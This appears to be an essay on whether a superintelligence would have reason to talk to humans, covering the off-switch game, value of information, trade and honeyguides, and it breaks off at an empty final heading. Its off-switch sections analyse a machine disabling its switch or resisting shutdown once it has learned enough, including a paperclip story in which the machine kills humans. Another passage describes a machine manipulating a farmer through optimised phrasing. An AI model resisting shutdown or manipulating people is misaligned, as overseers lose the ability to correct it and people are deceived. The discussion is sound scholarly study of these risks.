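# Would a Superintelligence Have Reason to Talk to Humans, and Could the Two Understand Each Other?

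## Three questions about talking to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every cognitive task. People have argued for decades about how such a mind would treat us, and they often claim that it wouldn't talk to us, just as we don't talk to ants. The blog post *People vs. ants* notes that this idea appears in science fiction and futurist predictions, and calls it absurd because thousands of biologists would spend much of their time talking to ants if ants could talk.

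Some people make the same claim about aliens. In Motherboard's *The dominant life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots*, the philosopher Susan Schneider guesses that superintelligent aliens are "not going to want to contact us", because their goals and incentives differ so much from ours. She calls this a gut feeling. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for alien signals, agrees, and says that nobody spends much time reading books with a goldfish. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), a paper on why we have heard from no other civilisation, argues that superintelligent AIs would get "more or less no benefit" from contacting us. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the less such beings may care what happens to us.

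The topic combines at least three questions: whether the machine has a reason to talk (motive), whether human terms can express its thoughts (capacity), and whether humans can tell what it intends (interpretation). Schneider's gut feeling concerns motive. In the same article, she also expects alien intelligence to be more sophisticated than anything humans can understand, which concerns capacity. Neither point implies the other, because a mind could be incomprehensible and still want to talk, or be easy to understand and have no interest in talking.

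*Writing a Social Insect Civilization* (Centauri Dreams, 2025) describes how a novelist invented a species of hive minds before working out a plot. The aliens turned out so strange that the novelist could not say why they would want anything to do with humans, or humans with them. The novelist disliked the stock answers, war and trade. But being unable to think of a motive for a strange mind is weak evidence that it has none.

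### One flood, three machines

An invented case shows each failure separately. A machine runs the dams on a river, and Marta grazes cattle on the low ground downstream. On Tuesday the machine decides to release water that will flood her field by Thursday.

Suppose the machine speaks Marta's language perfectly, its message is simple (move the cattle), and its record of honesty is so good that she would act at once. The machine lacks only a motive to warn her, so it sends nothing before the water comes. Its only goal is to keep the reservoir between two levels. Marta cannot affect those levels, the gauges supply better data about the river than she could, and the goal does not involve the cattle.

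Now suppose the machine has a reason to talk, because its designers gave it the goal of helping the people downstream judge its decisions for themselves. Suppose also that Marta has good grounds to trust it. She asks why the water must come this week and not next. The answer depends on a condition of the whole river basin, which the machine picks out from ten thousand readings of soil, snow and air pressure, and which predicts landslides better than anything hydrologists have a name for. The machine lists readings, draws maps and tries comparisons. Marta calls in a hydrologist, but neither of them can tell whether next week would do. She still understands that she should move the cattle, but she can't judge the machine's decision for herself because they lack shared concepts.

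In the last version, the machine has a reason to talk to Marta because it needs the field empty. It tells her, using ideas she has had since childhood, that the field will flood on Thursday and that she should move the cattle. A machine that meant to save the herd would send that message, but so would one that wanted the field clear to dig a channel there, whether or not a flood was coming. Marta understands the message, but she can't check the forecast before Thursday, so she doesn't know whether to believe it.

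Each case needs a different remedy. A machine that cared about cattle would have broken its silence, but caring would not have given the hydrologist the missing concept, and a perfect glossary would not convince a farmer who doubts the forecast. The questions still affect each other. If Marta cannot follow a reason, she cannot check it. A strong motive to talk can also be a bad sign, because the channel-digging machine may have more at stake in the conversation than the honest one.

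In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers only capacity. He sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow human instructions and asks whether humans could give it sensible ones, when it would have options to which our concepts are "an awkward fit at best". Humans can't give an example of an option they couldn't dream of, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one scenario, the humans may inform the ants but may not act for them. They manage to convey where the food and the predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus spreads through the helpless colonies. The humans have every reason to talk, and the failure does not depend on any doubt about their good faith. The thought experiment shows only that it is coherent for communication to work on some subjects and fail on others, but that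 is a useful corrective to the idea that two minds either can understand each other or can't.

### Superintelligence, and what exists now

The standard definition of a superintelligence, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, 2016). This sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Conitzer considers a system that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. With effort and help, people could still contribute usefully to its decisions. That may not be true of a system as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Conitzer doubts that the gap would stay small, and he offers quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp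 intuitively after a century, as some evidence that human comprehension has limits. Both systems meet Bostrom's definition, so an answer about "a superintelligence" may hold for one but not the other.

In the United States the phrase has recently acquired a second meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the government's own usage. For now the new term means the same as the old one in federal law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), so it doesn't indicate how capable a system is. A companion order sets up America.gov, which Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* describes as an "SI-enabled" platform where people will ask about federal services in plain language. Using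 it will count as talking to Super Intelligence in the official sense, but nobody has yet talked to a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The most capable general systems of late 2026 are built on language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of adjustable numerical weights) that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and use tools. These models learned from human writing and converse with people every day, so they don't fit older discussions well, which imagined minds from another star or minds drawn at random from all possible designs. None of them is a superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and treats superintelligence as something yet to be built. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* cites the International AI Safety Report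 2026 for the finding that current systems solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in multi-step projects. People disagree about how long these limits will last. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real-world performance lags far behind the forecasts, and that the gap is growing.

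### Concepts, representations and intentions

A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind uses to predict, reason and act. A representation is the internal state, such as a pattern of activity in a neural network, that carries a concept. A story in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) shows why we need both words. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. When she asks what the number means, the bank tells her that it represents her creditworthiness, which is low. She asks what makes it mean that, and the bank explains that programmers trained the network by adjusting it until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Lucie then points to a single unit in the middle of the network, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number represents about her, and the bank replies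 that it means nothing by itself.

The programmers trained the network so that the 550 would match a human concept, but nothing similar ties the 13,483 to one. It might represent part of a familiar concept, part of a concept no human has, or no concept at all, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Marta's trouble with the river basin arises when something like the 13,483 turns out to matter and somebody has to explain it.

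An intention is the goal that explains why an agent acts or speaks as it does. This definition does not require feelings or consciousness, so we can ask about a machine's intentions without first deciding whether it has an inner life. It also separates intention from meaning. In the last version of Marta's story, the sentence means the same thing whatever goal is behind it.

Both worries already appear in company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the essay to the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. One reason the essay gives is about capacity: something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its builders have aligned it perfectly. The essay adds that models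 have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is closer to a worry about interpretation, and it concerns systems that OpenAI already runs.

### Communicating, observing and manipulating

Communication means sending a signal that changes what the receiver believes or does because the receiver takes it to mean something. If the signal changes neither, or changes them for some other reason, the activity is not communication.

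Communication requires a sender. A machine that counts Marta's cattle by satellite and infers her routine from her electricity use is only observing her, because she has told it nothing. In the last of Conitzer's scenarios, humans who serve ants have stopped asking them about matters the ants can't understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand, partly from the little communication that is possible and partly from watching them. Its members never agree on how to do this. A machine that can learn about people by watching them has less need to ask them questions, and so less motive to talk to them. Humans can also observe machines. Engineers who examine the internal states of a neural network can learn about it without having to rely on its output.

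The other condition is that the message works through its meaning. If the machine stampedes the herd with a siren, it has moved the cattle without telling anyone anything. Manipulation is harder to classify, since it often uses meaningful sentences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes manipulation systems that could "reliably override human judgment and values", and this overriding distinguishes manipulation from communication. A machine that tells Marta a plain lie about the flood is still communicating, because she can ask for evidence and refuse to act without it. If it instead tries ten thousand phrasings on a simulation of Marta and sends the one that gets her to move the cattle whatever the evidence, it is manipulating her, even if the flood is real. A rough test is whether the message would still work on her once she knew how the machine had chosen it. Many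 cases will fall in between, because a skilful liar also thinks about phrasing.

Defenders of the ant claim tend to miss how this distinction affects it. A machine might have no use for anything people could tell it but still have a use for things they do, such as signing a contract or unlocking a door. It would then have a reason to send us messages but no interest in a conversation.

### Three senses of "worthless"

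The argument from motive usually rests on the premise that talking with humans would be worthless to the machine. This can mean that the machine would learn nothing new from what humans say. It can also mean that humans can't offer it anything in return, such as labour, permission or a promise to keep out of the way, or that it takes no interest in humans for their own sake.

In everyday life, each of these can occur without the other two, and any one is enough to start a conversation. A sailor listens to a stranger's warning about a reef, gives nothing in return and never thinks of the man again. A baker and a customer who dislike each other and have no news to share still speak, because one has bread and the other has money. A father listens to his small daughter describe the puddle they have both just walked through.

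Writers who call humans worthless to a superintelligence, or deny it, mean different things by worth. Shostak's goldfish comparison is about a lack of interest. The biologists in *People vs. ants* would want new information, and would probably be fond of ants as well. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) is about exchange, and attributes its absence to the lack of a common language. The 2024 paper uses the broad phrase "no benefit", but it also expects a superintelligent AI to help another one that asked if helping required little of it, so the AIs it imagines act on more than benefit in the narrow sense.

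An argument for silence therefore has to establish all three kinds of worthlessness. If any one of them fails, the machine has a reason to talk, though it might be too weak to act on. Sending a message has at least one drawback, since it can reveal what the sender knows. Whether the reason outweighs the drawbacks depends heavily on the machine's goals, which the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify. Marta's cattle matter a good deal to a machine that must keep the herd dry as well as manage the reservoir, but not to one that manages only the reservoir. Whether her message contains anything new depends much less on the machine's goals than on what it already knows and how much it could find out by watching her.

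## What a human message could tell a more capable mind

A message can contain news and still be useless to its receiver. Decision theorists measure its usefulness by the value of information, which is the expected result of the receiver's best choice with the message minus the expected result of the best choice without it. The receiver doesn't know beforehand what the message will be, so the expected result with the message is an average over all possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.

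Suppose the machine on Marta's river cares whether her herd stays dry. It can release water today or hold it back. Releasing is worth 10 if the cattle are on high ground and −20 if they are on the low field, and holding back is worth 0. The machine thinks there is a 30% chance that they are on the low field. Without asking, its best choice is to release, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If Marta truthfully tells it where the herd is, it releases in the 70% of cases where the cattle are on high ground and holds back in the rest, which is worth 7 on average, so her answer is worth 7 − 1 = 6.

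Now suppose the machine cares only about the reservoir, so that releasing is worth 10 wherever the cattle are. It would learn just as much about the herd from Marta's answer, but it would release the water whatever she said, so the answer is worth nothing to it. In general, a message has no value if the choice would be the same whatever the message said. A superintelligence could therefore have no reason to ask people about many things they know and it doesn't, because none of its decisions depend on them. If receiving a message uses no resources, its expected value to an ideal reasoner can't be negative, because the reasoner can always ignore it.

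### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple case in which a machine has a reason to consult a human. A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the human. It wants what is best for her but doesn't know U. She knows whether the action would be good for her, but she can't write down her preferences in a form that would settle the matter in advance.

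The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, whoever makes the choice.

A human who never errs lets the robot go ahead only when U isn't negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Without her, the robot has to choose using its average estimate of U, written E[U]. Its incentive to ask is therefore

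E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This incentive can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least as good as either alternative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, the incentive is positive, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

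The result holds only if the human's choice is connected to U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her decision, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. The paper compares such a human to lightning, since a robot has no reason to wait and see whether lightning strikes it.

The robot's reason to ask also depends on its goal, which is to maximise the human's welfare. If it had a different goal, it would learn little from her approval about whether the action served that goal, though she might still know a relevant fact. The game shows that a machine far more capable than a person could still have a reason to ask her a question, but not that a superintelligence would have that reason by default.

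### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler would be bad at judging whether something was wrong with it.

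They work out the trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to ask is σ² times a measure of how strongly the human's decision responds to U, minus |μ| times the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to ask when it is unsure and she is a good judge, and less when it already expects the action to be clearly good or bad.

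In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the bell-curve assumption and allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error. To compare the two kinds of error in a simple case of their model, suppose an action is worth +V with probability p, which is at least one half, and −V otherwise. The human misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad.

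- Acting at once yields V × p − V × (1 − p), or V(2p − 1).
- If the robot asks, the action is good and she allows it with probability p(1 − e), or it is bad and she allows it with probability (1 − p)e. Asking therefore yields V[p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e], which simplifies to V(p − e).
- The gain from asking is the difference, V(1 − p − e).

A robot that acts at once is wrong with probability 1 − p, so asking pays only if the human errs less often than the robot would. Here are some values for V = 10:

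| Chance the action is good (p) | Human error rate (e) | Act at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Waiting usually loses some value as well. If it loses 1, the gain in the top row falls from 2 to 1, and asking isn't worthwhile in any other row. In the bottom row the human never errs, but the robot is right so often that her judgement adds only 0.1. With higher stakes, such as V = 10,000, the same judgement adds 100, so asking is worthwhile even after losing 1 by waiting.

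The gain of −0.5 in the table is negative because the game gives the human a veto. If the robot could treat her answer as advice, it would ignore her whenever she was more likely to be wrong than it was, and the gain would be zero, consistent with the rule that a free message can't do harm.

The robot could also ask more people. Suppose it asks three people who each err 20% of the time, independently, and follows the majority. The majority errs only 10.4% of the time, so with p = 0.85 the gain becomes about 0.46. Even if a machine is more reliable than any single person, a group of people might tell it something useful, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

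Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add an earlier step in which the human tells the robot about her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then chooses whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or let her decide. They prove that if she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty about her tastes, letting her decide is never the best option. They also simulated 1,000 sets of tastes, with 30 error-prone comparisons for each. A robot that kept only a single best estimate, with no measure of its uncertainty, never deferred to her.

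The result is stronger if sending a message carries a penalty. A robot that is certain of her tastes then won't consult her, even if she never errs. Without the penalty, asking was as good as acting in that case, so any penalty at all makes acting the better choice. A superintelligence that already knows what we would say is in a similar situation.

Designers probably can't solve this just by making the machine very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is sharper when it has more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence presumably would.

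### The problem of fully updated deference

In the basic off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and decide for itself.

Critics of the approach call this the problem of fully updated deference, because a machine that has learned all it can from us no longer has a reason to defer to us. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It guesses blue. The humans try to switch it off, arguing that otherwise it will never be sure it has the right colour. The machine asks them what their favourite colour is, and they say red, so it kills them all and makes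 red paperclips.

The machine in this story has a reason to talk to humans because their answer changes what it does. But it needs only one answer, and after that it has no use for them as informants. The argument shows that this kind of reason can run out, not that a superintelligence would never talk to us. It also shows that having information a machine needs doesn't protect us once the machine has it.

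The same post reports an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defends the argument, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replies that the paperclip machine must have started out certain that humans want paperclips in one of three colours. He says a machine that began with broader beliefs about what humans want would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if its final picture of our wishes were only 0.1% off, we would probably still do far better than we would on our own.

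Yudkowsky answers that a machine will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence. It can predict that this will happen, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now in order to act on what it will know later. He thinks any learning rule we currently know how to write down would leave the machine far from true human values when it stopped asking.

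Defenders of the approach have developed Russell's reply. Suppose the machine's starting beliefs include our true wishes as a possibility. If it gathers all the evidence and correctly concludes that shutting it down would be bad for us, it serves our wishes by staying on. On this view, the harm in the paperclip story comes from starting beliefs that left out the truth, not from learning from humans.

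That diagnosis fits the story, but somebody still has to write a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited evidence. Many researchers wanted machines that accept correction because they doubted anyone could write one. A more modest hope is that the machine would take a long time to learn all it can from us. It would keep consulting us in the meantime, and researchers could use that time to improve their models of what people want and how they err.

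### What people know that a machine might not

The questions run out sooner if the machine has other ways to learn the answers. Marta's answer was worth 6 to a machine that had no other way of finding the herd. If a satellite picture would show the same thing at a cost of 1, her answer saves the machine only that 1, and the machine will use the satellite if asking her costs more. The advantage of asking is therefore the smaller of two amounts, the value of the information and the cost of the cheapest alternative, minus the cost of asking.

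Local facts are probably the easiest to get without conversation. Marta may know that a gate is broken or that a cow is about to calve, but a camera could show the gate and a sensor could monitor the cow. Somebody still has to realise that the gate is worth watching and then install the camera. Marta can mention the gate before the machine has thought to check it. A new machine with few sensors therefore has a good reason to listen to her, but that reason weakens as it gains more sensors.

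Wishes are harder to observe. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot can't fully work out how much a person values things from comparisons alone, because many scales of value would produce the same rankings. Behaviour can also mislead. A writer at Astral Codex Ten says he spent the day rewriting his post while frowning and cursing the keyboard, and asks whether that reveals a preference for doing so. He sometimes wants a thing but not its consequences, and sometimes doesn't know what he wants.

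Asking him would clear up some of this, even though people can misreport their own wishes. Some wishes may not exist until somebody asks. If Marta has never considered whether she would rather lose the low field or have a dam wall in front of her house, no record of her past behaviour contains the answer. A machine could try to predict what she would decide after thinking about it, but building a good enough model of her might take more work than asking her.

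People are often bad at predicting their own future choices. A machine that has watched Marta for years may know better than she does whether she will move the herd by noon. If she says she will, that can still be useful because it gives her a reason to do it, which makes her statement closer to a promise than a report. If her choice depends on a phone call that nobody has made yet, neither watching her nor asking her will reveal today what she will do.

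Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, given about half a minute of earlier speech. The average word carried about 4 bits of information, as much as a choice among 16 equally likely words. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

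A better predictor would find fewer bits of information in the same conversation, and fewer still if it had also watched the speakers for years. But the bit count measures how surprising the wording is, and surprising wording can be worthless to the listener. A "yes" that the listener expected can still confirm something important.

### Like talking to a tree

Even a valuable answer might take too long to arrive. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk suggests that an AI able to communicate at terabits per second would get bored waiting for people, who manage only bits per second, and compares the experience to "talking to a tree". He estimates that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time.

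His calculation counts a token as one bit, which is too low, but his conclusion still holds for many people. At 4 bits per word, a person would have to speak 21,600 words a day to average one bit per second.

The rate is higher while somebody is speaking. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found an average of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the researchers multiplied the information in each syllable, which ranged from 5 to 8 bits, by the number of syllables per second. Bergey and DeDeo got a much lower figure, 13 bits per second, because they took more of the context into account, which makes words more predictable. "Protein", for example, is a fairly rare word, but it is not very surprising in a sentence about why people should eat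 fish.

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour generally runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the text is predictable. World-class memorisers of binary digits manage about 5 bits per second.

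Musk's remedy is a faster connection. Fortune (2024) reports that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, plans to give some patients a higher communication rate than people typically have. An article from Caltech, where Zheng and Meister work, says that according to their study, our brains would still communicate through such an interface at 10 bits per second. That may be too confident, because *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, which leaves open what a different interface could achieve.

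Talking to people could still be worthwhile even if they are limited to 10 bits per second. Marta's answer about the herd was a single yes or no, at most one bit, and it was worth 6. Zheng and Meister themselves show how much a few bits can do with the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one thing from about a million.

A superintelligence can also do other work while it waits for someone's next word, just as a web server keeps serving other users while one types. It could talk to many people at once. If eight billion people each supplied 10 bits per second, the total would be 80 gigabits per second, although much of it would be repetition.

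Waiting for a person to answer is a problem when a decision is urgent. The river machine loses almost nothing by giving Marta a minute on Tuesday to answer a question about a flood on Thursday, but a machine trading shares within milliseconds can't ask anyone. Asking is also less useful when the machine could find the answer another way before the person finishes speaking. The speed argument is therefore strong only for quick decisions and for facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

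### What human input adds to a stronger system

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that involving humans would make almost no problem easier for a superintelligence. Its evidence comes from narrower systems. A human and an AI together play chess better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI would by itself.

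The off-switch example suggests one way such losses can arise. With p = 0.85 and e = 0.2, giving the human a veto made the result worse, while a machine free to ignore her would have lost nothing. People who wrongly overrule a better system would cause the same kind of loss. So a team can do poorly even when the human has something useful to say, if it gives her opinion too much weight.

Chess is also an unusually bad test of whether people have useful information, because both players can see the whole board and the goal is fixed. A human has no private facts or wishes to report and can contribute only judgement, which is where the machine is stronger. In medicine, a doctor reading the same notes as an AI is in much the same position, but an AI that diagnoses better without the doctor may still need to ask the patient where it hurts.

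Yudkowsky and Soares's site also answers the argument that humans would be useful because they think differently. It argues that a superintelligence that wanted diverse advice could design many kinds of AI minds, which could be far more diverse than humans and take fewer resources to run. This is a good reply to the example of the three voters, where the machine needs independent judgements but not necessarily from people. It works less well for private facts and wishes, since a thousand new AI advisers would not know where Marta had left her cattle unless one of them looked or asked her.

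## What humans could offer in exchange

A machine with nothing to learn from people might still want their work, their property or a promise to keep out of its way. People who doubt this often say that humans don't trade with ants. They usually mean that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take anything we did want. The researcher Katja Grace disputed both points in her 2023 essay on trading with ants.

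### Hiring ants

Grace begins with work that ants could do for us. They could clean crevices, pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, carry glue to a crack inside a pipe, or chase other insects off crops. We couldn't get much of this by force. Attacking a colony would only let us kill the ants and take their soil and a few mouthfuls of food.

Grace then argues that we could afford to pay the ants. Each day an ant eats about 2 milligrams, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging.

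Grace estimates what ants would do for the money by looking at meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial) in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs fall on a small cafeteria's floor each day, so a colony could keep it clean for about $5. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States. She expects ants to have a bigger advantage over people inside pipes and on skyscrapers.

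These rough guesses leave out the work of supervising the ants, and few customers would eat in a cafeteria where ants work. But the argument holds if just one job is worth more to us than the ants' food, and Grace lists about twenty candidates.

If humans and ants could both gain from trade, something else must be preventing it. Grace says the obstacle is that we can't tell ants what we want, or that we would give them something in return. A superintelligence could tell us, so she thinks the comparison with ants fails.

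Grace argues that trade needs very few shared concepts, so it could be possible even if a superintelligence's concepts were as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ant's. For example, we would gain from being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", or to promise them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house.

Her explanation may overstate the role of language. Grace herself allows that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Critics go further and say that ants are physically suited to these jobs but lack the intelligence to do them. An ant could walk into a naval shipyard unnoticed, but it couldn't tell a submarine from a shed. On this view, we can't communicate with ants because they can't think flexibly enough, and a superintelligence might be unable to communicate with us for the same reason.

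The objection is weak for simple bargains. People can remember an offer, connect what they do now with a later reward, and stop doing something when asked. Even a dog's level of understanding would probably be enough for many of the jobs on Grace's list, though a dog learns them through training, which doesn't require its agreement. The objection is stronger for complicated work. If a machine offered a trade for help with a task no human could follow, our ability to remember the offer would be of little use.

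Grace also weakens her own case by conceding that machines may eventually do everything we can, whereas ants can do many things we can't. We would then be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to us. A machine might go on trading with ants for longer than with humans, since it could probably work out how to talk to them. She adds that AI could become very powerful well before it can do everything humans can, so people might keep a range of niche uses for a while.

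### Honeyguides

The partnership between people and the greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, tests whether trade needs many shared concepts. Honeyguides eat beeswax and know where the bees' nests are. But bees can sting them to death, as Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* reports. People can subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, but they have trouble finding it. The bird chatters to attract a person's attention, then leads them from tree to tree towards a nest. The person takes the honey and the bird eats the wax. University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) traces written accounts of the partnership back to a Portuguese missionary in 1588, and says it involves no conventional training or coercion.

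Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique call the birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call in particular. Spottiswoode accompanied two Yao hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a portable speaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was the honey-hunting call, a Yao speaker saying a word or his own name, or the call of a ring-necked dove, with 24 searches for each. Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016) gives the results:

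| Recording | Chance that a bird guided the hunters | Chance that it showed them a nest |
|---|---|---|
| Honey-hunting call | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Human words | 25% | 16.7% |
| Dove call | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The recorded words show that the birds distinguished the honey-hunting call from other human speech. The loudness of the recordings made no difference, so the birds weren't just hearing that call more easily. The birds' signals are also informative to the hunters, who found at least one bees' nest on 73 of the 97 hunts where a bird guided them.

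The calls vary from place to place. Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a melodic whistle. Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood later played both calls in both countries. University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* reported in 2023 that honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate with people who gave the Hadza whistle as with people who gave the Yao call. In Mozambique, the birds were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. The researchers compare the calls to words, which have arbitrary sounds but agreed meanings.

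It is less clear that the bird and the hunter have a bargain. Yao hunters put out wax for the bird on beds of leaves, but Hadza hunters bury or burn much of the wax because they believe a hungry bird will guide them again. The birds still guide the Hadza. Some honeyguides also eat wax without having guided anyone (Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, *Guides and cheats*, 2023).

Several African traditions hold that a honeyguide leads people to a dangerous animal as punishment for not rewarding it. In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) report that on 4 of 108 hunts in 2018, birds led people to animals other than bees: three snakes and a dead galago (a small primate). They found no sign that this happened more often where people had recently failed to provide wax, though four cases are too few to be sure. They think the birds probably misremembered where the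 nests were. They also asked 21 Yao hunters why they reward the birds, and all said it keeps the birds guiding. So the hunters may reward the birds because they believe the birds would otherwise stop helping, even if they wouldn't.

The honeyguide example supports Grace's claim about concepts. The bird doesn't need to know what honey is for, and a few sounds are enough for both sides to gain. But the arrangement depends on long-standing habits, and people can't propose new terms to a honeyguide. They could negotiate with a superintelligence in much more detail.

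In other ways, the honeyguide's position is better than ours might be. It knows something that people can't get out of it by force, and it wants the wax while they want the honey. But a person who keeps bees or buys sugar doesn't need a guide, and the partnership has vanished from many parts of Africa. It is still common in Eswatini, but *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that it survives there mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle.

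### Trading with someone who is better at everything

A honeyguide is better than people at finding bees' nests, but economists argue that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which means being able to make something while giving up less of other goods than the other side would.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, applies this to humans and machines. Suppose a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is far more efficient at both, but it gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes. The person gives up only one, so she has the comparative advantage in videos.

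If a human makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make. Both gain at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

But Armstrong points out that the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used for hers. Buying a video from her saves the AI 10 joules, while taking her energy gains it 10,000, so it would much rather take the energy. The theory of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than theft.

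If something reliably prevents theft, the person should stop making videos and sell her energy. Suppose the AI gives her 1,000 hamburgers, instead of two, for the 10,000 joules. It spends 5,000 joules making them and keeps the other 5,000. Because her property is worth far more to the AI than her work, the AI has a good reason to rob her unless her ownership is secure.

Armstrong's figures also show why a person might have work and still not earn enough to live on. The AI will never pay more than 20 joules' worth of goods for a video, because it can make one itself with 20 joules. If the person had to buy her energy in competition with the AI, she could pay up to 10,000 joules' worth of goods for the energy to make a video and earn back at most 20.

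### Horses and sunlight

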